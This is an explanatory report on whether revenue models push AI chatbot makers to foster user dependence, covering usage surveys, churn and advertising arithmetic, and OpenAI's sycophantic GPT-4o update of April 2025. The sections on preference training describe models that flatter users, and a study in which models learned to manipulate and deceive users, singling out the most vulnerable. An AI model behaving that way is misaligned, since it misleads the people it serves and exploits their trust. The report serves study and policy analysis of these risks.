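# Commercial incentives for AI products to make users dependent, and how regulators have responded

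## What user dependence is and how AI products make money

User dependence is a pattern of use that a person finds hard to reduce or do without, even when it works against their own aims. Dependence on AI chatbots takes two main forms. Some people come to need a chatbot for comfort or company, and others stop checking what it tells them. Companies that sell chatbots need people to come back. Researchers, regulators and the companies disagree about whether this need leads companies to build products that make people dependent, and about what consumer protection law can do if it does.

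### From ordinary use to dependence

Most chatbot use, such as a one-off request to ChatGPT to convert a recipe to metric units, involves no dependence. Reliance begins when a person counts on the tool, and that reliance is often justified. For example, a bookkeeper who has tested a chatbot's spreadsheet formulas against known totals for months has good reason to trust them and now check only the unusual ones.

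Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answers or advice without the checking that their error rate calls for. A student who used to look up every reference an AI system gave but now copies them unread is overrelying, even if the references all turn out to be real. Researchers often define overreliance more narrowly. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that in studies of AI-assisted decisions, the term means accepting output that is wrong or harmful. That definition suits laboratory studies, but it excludes the student whose unchecked references happened to be real. Less checking is needed as models improve, so a habit that was careless with one model may be reasonable with its successor.

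Emotional dependence means needing an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that becomes compulsive or displaces other people. An example is a lonely man who means to log off at eleven but is still typing at three, and who has stopped returning his sister's calls. Such a case involves no wrong answer that anyone can point to, and a limit based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look at the character of the use. They call turning to a chatbot for support "emotional reliance" and do not regard it as a problem in itself. It becomes "emotional overreliance", their near equivalent of emotional dependence, when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or weakens the person's autonomy.

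They applied this definition to 114 conversations donated by adult users of two companion apps. At least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm appeared in 10.5%. The behaviours are warning signs at most, but a transcript will miss any harm that the user never typed about.

### Companions and assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Examples include Replika, whose maker promises a friend "with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved", and Character.AI, where people talk to customisable characters. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a chatbot sold for many tasks.

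Both kinds of product run on large language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations, and in practice they overlap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, this is because assistants reply in a conversational tone and can recall earlier questions and tailor their responses, and because many do not steer away from talk that turns emotional or intimate. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they did not design their chatbots for emotional support, but have acknowledged that people use them for it.

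A report for Virginia's legislature, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), takes the argument further and concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the language model and the design features, however the product is labeled. This is persuasive about the technology but less so about the business. A firm that sells only companionship depends on the user's relationship with the chatbot, while OpenAI can also earn money from a person who only writes code.

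US federal bills also differ on which chatbots to cover. The House version of the CHAT Act, a bill on chatbots and children, would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The version of the GUARD Act that a Senate committee reported defines covered chatbots by what they do, including whether they simulate a sustained relationship. An assistant that chats warmly every evening could meet the GUARD Act's definition but not the CHAT Act's.

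### How many people use them, and for what

Assistants such as ChatGPT have far more users than companion apps. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Character.AI reported over 20 million monthly users in 2025, and Replika has millions.

The fullest US figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center that February. About half use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, including 4% who use them "almost constantly". Among adults, 44% use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, while a tenth or fewer use Character.AI. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that 42% of adults search for information with chatbots, a fifth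 seek medical advice, and 38% of employed adults use them for work. Chatbot use is more common among teenagers. JCOTS cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of US teens used chatbots.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company vary much more. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey by the polling firm Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. eMarketer's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* summarises a different Gallup study of nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* draws on a 2026 poll that asked US adults about social use of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

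| Survey | People asked | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, from Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew, from Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gallup, from eMarketer | US adults aged 18–28 | AI as a friend | 23% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | Social interactions with AI models | 27% |
| Gallup, from Gault | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | AI as a companion | 33% |

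Age explains part of the spread, since the youngest adults in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) report emotional support at twice the overall rate. Wording probably explains much of the rest. Elon's 27% includes anyone who has used an assistant for social, emotional or personal purposes, and only 31% of that group consider the AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. That is about 8% of internet-using adults, much closer to Pew's figures. The widely quoted statistic that 72% of US teenagers have tried an AI companion comes from a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the survey's results may include general assistants.

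The pattern is similar among young Europeans. Nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026).

None of these figures shows how many users are dependent. The surveys record what people use chatbots for, so someone who seeks comfort once a month gives the same answer as someone who cannot stop. In the 16-country survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Overreliance is even harder to measure in a poll, because people who fail to check an answer rarely know what they missed. In the US study of young adults, 65% said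 AI weakens critical thinking, but their opinions don't measure the actual risk.

If even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users were emotionally dependent on it, that would be 12 million people.

### Where the money comes from

The simplest way to charge is a flat subscription, where the customer pays the same amount each month however much they use the product, within any limits the plan sets. OpenAI sells individuals two such ChatGPT plans, Plus and Pro. Replika has a free version for simple chat and three paid tiers, Pro, Ultra and Platinum, which add features such as role-play, image generation and a choice of relationship status. SeniorTalk, a companion for lonely older people that runs inside Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp, starts at $14.90 a month.

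Few users of the big assistants pay. OpenAI counts more than 100 million ChatGPT subscribers, including those on business plans, and Faisal estimates that this is about one in twelve weekly users. To earn money from the others, OpenAI began selling advertising on its free and lower-cost tiers in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch. The system matches advertisements to the current conversation, and OpenAI states that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, assuming its products reach 2.75 billion people a week by then. The Information reports that Google has also taken steps to sell advertising in its chatbot.

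Apps can also be free to start and charge for extras, such as a new character, a picture, or more messages once the user reaches a daily limit. In-app purchases and message limits are common among companion apps, and free plans for general assistants usually have limits too. Companion apps are numerous but earn little by industry standards. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* counts 337 active, revenue-earning apps worldwide in 2025, 128 of them released that year, with combined mobile revenue of $82 million in the first half of the year. OpenAI alone took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

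Software developers mostly pay by use. They connect their products to a company's model through a programming interface (API), and the company bills them for the amount of text the model processes. If a small companion app rents its model this way, every message costs the app's owner money, even when the user pays a flat fee or nothing.

Finally, some companies sell business contracts to organisations, which pay for their staff, patients or clients to use the product. ChatGPT has Business and Enterprise plans, and in December 2026 OpenAI extended a proactive assistant to several of its paid plans (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The assistant takes on continuing tasks without waiting for a prompt. Some emotional support products have also moved to this model. Consumers can now use Woebot, a chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, only through a health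 provider, an employer or another partner.

A single firm can combine these business models. OpenAI names advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise sales and usage-based APIs as parts of its business, so the same AI model may serve both customers who pay according to how much they use it and customers whose use is funded by advertising.

### Measures, designs and training

Engagement is how much people use a product, which companies measure in messages, minutes or active days. Retention is the share of users who stay from one period to the next, and churn is the share who leave. All three can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A chatbot that solves a problem in two minutes may have low engagement and high retention.

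A dark pattern is a design that leads users to act for the seller's benefit and against their own interests or wishes, such as a cancellation button hidden behind five screens. EU texts also use the term "deceptive design", and EU proposals use "addictive design" for features likely to cause compulsive or excessive use. In a chatbot, the dark pattern can be part of the conversation itself, such as a reply that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye.

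Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise without anyone intending it, through preference training, a standard step in building chatbots. The company has a model produce different answers to the same question, and people, or other models standing in for them, rate which is better. The company then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, the model will drift towards agreement.

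### The points in dispute

Consumer protection law exists to stop sellers from misleading people or unfairly distorting their choices. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce it. In the European Union, national consumer authorities enforce it, and the European Commission coordinates cross-border cases.

This law is relevant here only if companies earn more when users become dependent. One view is that they do, because dependent users renew their subscriptions and see more advertisements. The opposing view is that heavy users are expensive to serve and people abandon products that treat them badly. Even if dependence is profitable, companies may choose not to encourage it, and the evidence for that is in how their products respond when a user disagrees or tries to leave.

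Whether these interactions cause harm is also disputed. The Congressional Research Service observes that much of what is known about them comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but recommended legislation because it judged the observable risks serious enough. In a Pew survey reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of American adults said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse.

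It is unclear whether the law can be applied to the designs that worry people. Consumer law has long covered false claims and hidden fees, but a chatbot can keep a lonely person talking late into the night without saying anything false.

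## The case that revenue rewards dependence

The argument that dependence is profitable draws mostly on social media, where companies that relied on advertising learned to hold attention for as long as they could. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the same "attention economy" gives chatbot companies a reason to maximise the number of users, the time each one spends and the sensitive information each one gives away. On this view, companies do better by exploiting the features that lead to overuse than by fixing them. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two other US consumer groups, argues more narrowly that because flattery can keep people talking, developers may come to see sycophancy as "a feature rather than a bug".

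Goutbeek (2026) makes the fullest version of the argument in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a think tank. Investors fund a platform to offer an excellent product at a loss until it has a large following. The platform then turns to advertisers, who want attention and precise targeting, and the product gets worse for its users. How much worse depends on how hard it is for them to leave. Facebook's users stayed because their friends were there. Chatbot users have no such tie to one another, but Goutbeek argues that attachment to the chatbot can also keep them from leaving. If so, companies that cultivate deeper attachment have an advantage over their rivals, whether or not the attachment benefits users.

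The argument rests on two claims. The first is that users who find it hard to stop using a product are worth more money to the company than users who don't. The second is that companies will end up building products that are hard to stop using, either on purpose or because their ordinary methods of improving a product have that result.

### What a subscriber is worth

For a flat monthly subscription, the first claim is a matter of arithmetic. A common approximation is:

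customer value ≈ (monthly price − monthly serving cost) ÷ monthly churn

A subscriber's value is the monthly price minus the serving cost, divided by churn, the share of subscribers who leave each month. Serving cost is what the company spends on computing to answer that customer. If churn is 5%, the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months. A plan that sells for $20 a month and costs $8 to serve leaves the company $12 a month, or $240 over those 20 months. If churn falls to 4%, the average stay rises to 25 months and the subscriber is worth $300.

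The company would have to raise the price to $23 or cut the serving cost to $5 to gain the same $60 with churn still at 5%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for other figures. Each further one-point drop in churn is also worth more than the last. Going from 4% to 3% would add another $100.

The formula gives the same result whatever a customer's reason for staying. A translator who keeps paying because the tool saves her an hour a day lowers churn as much as a man who has tried three times to cancel but can't face losing the character he talks to at night. A company that tracks only renewals cannot tell them apart. The man probably sends more messages, however, and if they cost enough to answer, he may not be profitable to keep.

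### What companion apps charge for

Companion apps often charge for features that make the relationship feel closer. Hengesbach and Winters report that Character.AI is free, but its paid version, c.ai+, has better memory and no pop-up advertisements. Replika lets only paying users choose their relationship status. It charged about $70 a year around 2023, according to a news headline that Claypool cites. The AI company xAI added animated companions, including a sexualised anime girl, to a mode of its Grok assistant for paying subscribers.

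Replika also once began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI when Replika ran on its technology, recalled those posts in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The posts suggest that some users were in no position to refuse the new charge, and the formula implies that a seller benefits from having such users.

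Replika's own research found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or divorce, according to a Harvard case study that Claypool describes. Executives and investors considered turning the app into a mental health product but decided against it. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder, mentioned the health and publicity risks of serving "people on the edge". Claypool offers no evidence that the company set its prices with those users in mind.

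The companion market is small. The analytics firm Appfigures projected that it would bring in just over $120 million in 2025, or about $360,000 per app. The commercial stakes are larger for general assistants, whose newest source of revenue is advertising.

### Why advertising rewards the extra message

Each extra message from a subscriber on a flat fee costs the company a little and brings in no extra revenue. Advertising can turn that loss into a profit. Suppose an advertisement earns 2 cents and appears under one answer in ten, so the average message brings in 0.2 cents. If an answer costs 0.1 cents to generate, the company makes 0.1 cents on each message. A person who sends ten messages a day is then worth 1 cent a day, and a person who sends 200 is worth 20 cents. If an answer costs 0.3 cents, the company instead loses 20 cents a day on the heavier user. The incentive therefore exists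 only when average advertising revenue per message exceeds the cost of an answer.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads into ChatGPT, and began testing them in the United States in February. The ads go to people on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch* reports that they appear beneath the answers and are labeled as sponsored. According to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026), OpenAI does not show ads to people under 18 or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI has also said that advertisers cannot see private chats. It has promised always to offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that it has not ruled out extending them to other paid tiers.

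ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue passed $100 million within about six weeks and reached $1 billion in late August. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure projects a shopping peak over a whole year, so that rate may not last. If revenue climbed steadily between those milestones and then held at the Cyber Monday rate through December, the total for 2026 would still be only roughly $850 million, about a third of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI expected in April, as The Daily Upside reported.

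For now, OpenAI depends on advertising far less than the social media companies do. According to Goutbeek, Meta earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising. OpenAI projects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, and a full year of ad revenue at the Cyber Monday rate would supply less than a tenth of that.

OpenAI plans to increase its annual advertising revenue per user roughly twentyfold. At the rate before the holidays, advertising brought in about $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI's forecast to investors was $100 billion in 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 each. It could get part of the way without people using ChatGPT more. In March, fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an advertisement on a given day, so OpenAI could show advertisements more often, and it could charge advertisers more as targeting improves. Longer and more frequent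 conversations would also help, and OpenAI has reason to use every available method because it is behind its forecast.

The ban on advertisements near mental health topics weakens the incentive to encourage dependence in the conversations that most worry critics. If OpenAI applies the rule strictly, a two-hour conversation about a user's despair earns no advertising revenue and costs money to serve. But the conversation can still build a habit. Someone who confides in ChatGPT at night is likely to ask it the next day which running shoes to buy, and that conversation can carry an advertisement. It is less clear how the rule treats a lonely person's warm chats, which may never touch on health.

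Advertisers pay for precise targeting as well as attention, and Goutbeek sees this as a reason for companies to encourage users to confide in chatbots. People tell a chatbot more when it responds with empathy or seems more human, and what they tell it can make advertising more valuable. A former OpenAI researcher wrote on resigning that people had told chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs about God. The researcher warned that advertising built on that archive could manipulate users in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand. OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers addresses only part of this worry, because OpenAI itself matches advertisements to conversations. Goutbeek also doubts that such promises last, and points out that Facebook once promised users strong control over their data.

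Google has also taken early steps towards advertising in its chatbot, and Claypool reports that Meta and Snap have announced plans to use what people type to their chatbots for commercial purposes such as targeted advertising. Anthropic has used its different approach as a selling point. Its first Super Bowl advertising campaign mocked OpenAI's decision to introduce advertising, according to 杨 (2026) in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

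### Memory, persona and the cost of leaving

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by moving to a rival. It is almost zero for a chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations, but stored memories raise it. For example, an assistant that a woman has talked to for two years can draw on her children's names, the history of her back pain and her dispute with her landlord. A rival may be just as capable, but she would have to tell it everything again, and its advice would be worse for the first few weeks. Her reluctance to switch shows up in the formula as lower churn.

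This kind of memory makes the service better, which accounts for most of the woman's reluctance, but it also feeds attachment. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) lists perfect recall, constant availability and emotional mimicry among the traits that make companions both comforting and prone to create dependence. Character.AI puts better memory in its paid version, so paying customers also get the version that is harder to replace.

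A chatbot's familiar persona is harder to move to a competitor than the facts it has stored about a user. Those facts can in principle go into a file that another company's product reads, but a manner of speaking comes from one company's model and its settings. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, which had a cooler tone. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* took the reaction as a sign that people with no AI-related delusions can also form powerful attachments. Earlier, when Replika removed erotic role-play, users mourned as if for a partner, and the company restored the feature for some of them.

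Goutbeek treats both reversals as evidence that attachment works as lock-in. They do show that attached customers can make a company change course. They are weaker evidence about profit, because each company may have been responding to distress that it had caused. But OpenAI later set 13 February 2026 as the date to retire GPT-4o for good, despite another user revolt, and said that 0.1% of users still chose the model every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. If each paid $20 a month, they brought in $24 million a year, roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. OpenAI's willingness to upset such a small group of devoted users is weak evidence of how it would treat a much larger one.

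### From thumbs-up to shipped model

Preference training can also make a chatbot agreeable when nobody at the company wants users to become dependent. When the ratings come from the product's own users, the process, much of which appears in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

1. Some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.
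2. The company turns those ratings into a reward signal, a score that estimates how much users will like an answer.
3. In a stage called reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to many prompts. Software scores each answer on several signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight of each signal decides which one wins when they conflict.
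4. Staff pick the most promising versions and run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. They then compare ratings, preferences and patterns of use.
5. The company releases the winner to everyone, and its users supply the next round of ratings.

People rate an answer before they know how its advice turns out. Suppose a man asks for an opinion on his plan to put his savings into a food truck. One version of the model points out that he has left insurance and repairs out of his budget, and another tells him that the plan shows real vision. He gives the second a thumbs-up. Eight months later the truck breaks down and he has no money to fix it, but he has no way to report that outcome in his rating. Across millions of ratings, a small preference for praise is enough to make the model more flattering.

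The A/B test is a poor safeguard against this because it measures much the same thing. A model that has learned to please people will also please its testers, and staff may mistake the testers' approval for independent evidence that the update is good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win approval, a danger the researchers demonstrated before it reached a major product. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so their average behavior across all users would have looked fine. Extra safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation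 in others. Because other language models played the users, the experiment showed what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real people would reward manipulation, a question OpenAI could partly answer within six months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI later concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the new signal had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes give higher ratings to agreeable answers. Stored memories also made the sycophancy worse in some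 cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

Engineers had built many versions of the model and A/B tested a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's broader tests of the model's abilities and behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of those checks. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

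OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new version in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But according to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

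OpenAI then released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, its staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

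OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said that problems of behaviour or personality could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

The withdrawal was also less complete than it seemed. OpenAI restored an update from late March, known internally as GG, and described it as more balanced, although Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which was less validating, replaced GG as the default only in August.

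### What companies decided and what critics infer

The GPT-4o record is good evidence for the second claim, that ordinary product methods can lead to a chatbot that is hard to stop using. OpenAI has admitted that it trained on user approval, that this probably made the model more sycophantic, and that it released the update despite its testers' doubts because users liked it. The evidence that people came back more often comes from employees whom reporters did not name. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure patterns of use, among other things, but did not say that daily return decided the release. Nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI chose the update to make people dependent. A company with that aim would also have been unlikely to withdraw the update within four days, although keeping it amid public ridicule would have hurt the company.

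In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

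OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Altman wrote the same October that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wants one, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". People do go back to tools that work, as Wong suggests. But Turley's message, as employees described it, linked the need for growth to a safer model's failure to connect with users, which is closer to the critics' account than to Wong's.

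The evidence about Meta's motives is mostly second-hand. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Claypool summarises, early versions of Meta's companions were harder to steer into romantic talk, and managers including Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that the developers were being too cautious. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher who now works for an AI safety nonprofit, explained the design in commercial terms, saying that companies can best keep people coming back if they "prey on our deepest desires" for attention and approval. Lee's remark is an informed opinion about Meta's reasons rather than a record of them.

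Some people in the industry saw the risk early. In 2020, OpenAI was debating whether to let Replika keep using its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought this was risky, while others at the company argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users was both foreseeable and foreseen.

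## The case that costs, competition and user choice restrain it

People who hold the opposing view point out that a chatbot company pays for the computing behind each reply, whereas a television network spends nothing extra when a viewer leaves the set on all night. They add that unhappy customers can leave, that some rivals compete on honesty, and that adults may enjoy a product that worries other people. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people whom ChatGPT really helps will keep subscribing, so the company's goals match theirs.

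### When a loyal customer loses money

In the earlier example, a subscriber who paid $20 a month and cost $8 to serve was worth $240 at 5% monthly churn and $300 at 4%. That assumed the serving cost stayed the same. But if the company lowers churn by making its chatbot ask a follow-up question after every answer and send a friendly message each evening, subscribers also send more messages, which raises the serving cost. At 4% churn, a subscriber is worth (20 − serving cost) ÷ 0.04. That is $240 again if the serving cost reaches $10.40, and $200 if it reaches $12. Above $10.40, the company is worse off than before, even though subscribers stay for an average of 25 months instead of 20.

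A 30% increase in serving cost is therefore enough to cancel the gain. The heaviest users are a bigger problem. If the average subscriber costs $8, someone who sends three times as many messages costs about $24, and the company loses $4 for every month they stay.

The cost argument applies to designs that lengthen conversations, but much less to designs that make leaving harder, because a hidden cancellation button keeps subscribers without adding messages.

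This restraint also depends on users paying a flat fee. On ChatGPT's free and Go tiers, which carry advertisements, an extra message can bring in enough revenue to cover its cost. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* says that when personalisation is on, the system can also use selected signals from a person's wider use of ChatGPT. A long history may therefore be valuable even if most of it carried no advertisements. Paid message packs remove the restraint. A companion app that sells 100 messages for $5 and spends $1 answering them makes $4 on each pack, so it earns the most from people who can't stop buying them.

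Falling computing costs also weaken the restraint. If the $8 serving cost in the example dropped to 80 cents, cutting churn from 5% to 4% would increase profit unless the serving cost then rose to $4.64, nearly six times as much. But companies often spend such savings on larger models and longer reasoning, so the cost of serving a subscriber may fall more slowly than the cost of an answer.

### Buyers, rivals and courts

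A law firm that buys a chatbot to check contracts loses money if the chatbot praises a bad clause, and it gains nothing when its staff chat for longer. Such customers give developers a reason to value accuracy. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported that Anthropic was gaining ground with businesses as the "safer, more predictable" provider. Consumers may benefit as well, since the same model often serves both markets. But a company can make its consumer product warmer through instructions alone, and a companion app sold only to individuals has no business customers to satisfy.

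Some companies also use candour as a selling point with consumers. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign carried the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Anthropic argued in *Claude is a space to think* that even advertisements that did not affect the answers would reward time spent and return visits, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) suggested that the emphasis on safety may give Claude a competitive edge, and quoted Anthropic's Amanda Askell as saying that it is fine for a chatbot to tell people something hard to hear. Anthropic has not ruled out advertising in future, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it changes its mind. It also sells subscriptions, so like its competitors it benefits when customers stay.

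Competition restrains dependence only if customers prefer the more candid product, and there is evidence that many don't. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, defends the industry and treats this finding as a reason to leave such models on the market. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that the market will correct them. OpenAI's "Code Orange" over its safer chatbot in October 2025 is further evidence for that doubt. Around the same time, Gizmodo reported, OpenAI announced that it would relax some restrictions to allow more "personality", as well as erotica for verified adults.

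Reputational pressure works faster. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic April 2025 update within days, amid public ridicule. Users have also publicly objected to AI companions that pressed them to stay when they said goodbye. But this pressure depends on faults that users can capture in a screenshot, which they can't do with a habit that builds up over a year of pleasant use.

The threat of liability is stronger but narrower. A mother sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and in May 2025 a court let most of her claims proceed, according to American Action Forum. The company, which faced other suits over the deaths of minors, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Such cases give developers a powerful reason to prevent the worst outcomes, but much less reason to worry about a user who stops seeing his friends, because he would struggle to prove harm in court.

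### What developers have promised

OpenAI made its fullest commitment in an August 2025 statement, which said "Our goal isn’t to hold your attention" and added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These have two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label refers to stopping. When OpenAI announced advertising, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

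These promises cover time spent but not how often users return, which OpenAI counts as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who opens the app forty times a day, for a minute of reassurance each time, would add little to time spent, but their frequent returns would count as a success.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, tells Claude not to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for example, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. The document says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because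 the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion.

This is a better standard than minutes of use, but it is harder for anyone outside the company to check. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution. Ambrose cites a finding that 9% of Claude's answers were sycophantic, but the figure comes from Anthropic's own research on people who asked Claude for personal guidance.

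The outside evidence on OpenAI is mixed. New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The internal memo they described, which set a goal of 5% more daily users, came only two months after the August statement. That goal doesn't break the promise about time spent, but it shows that OpenAI can keep the promise while still pursuing more daily users.

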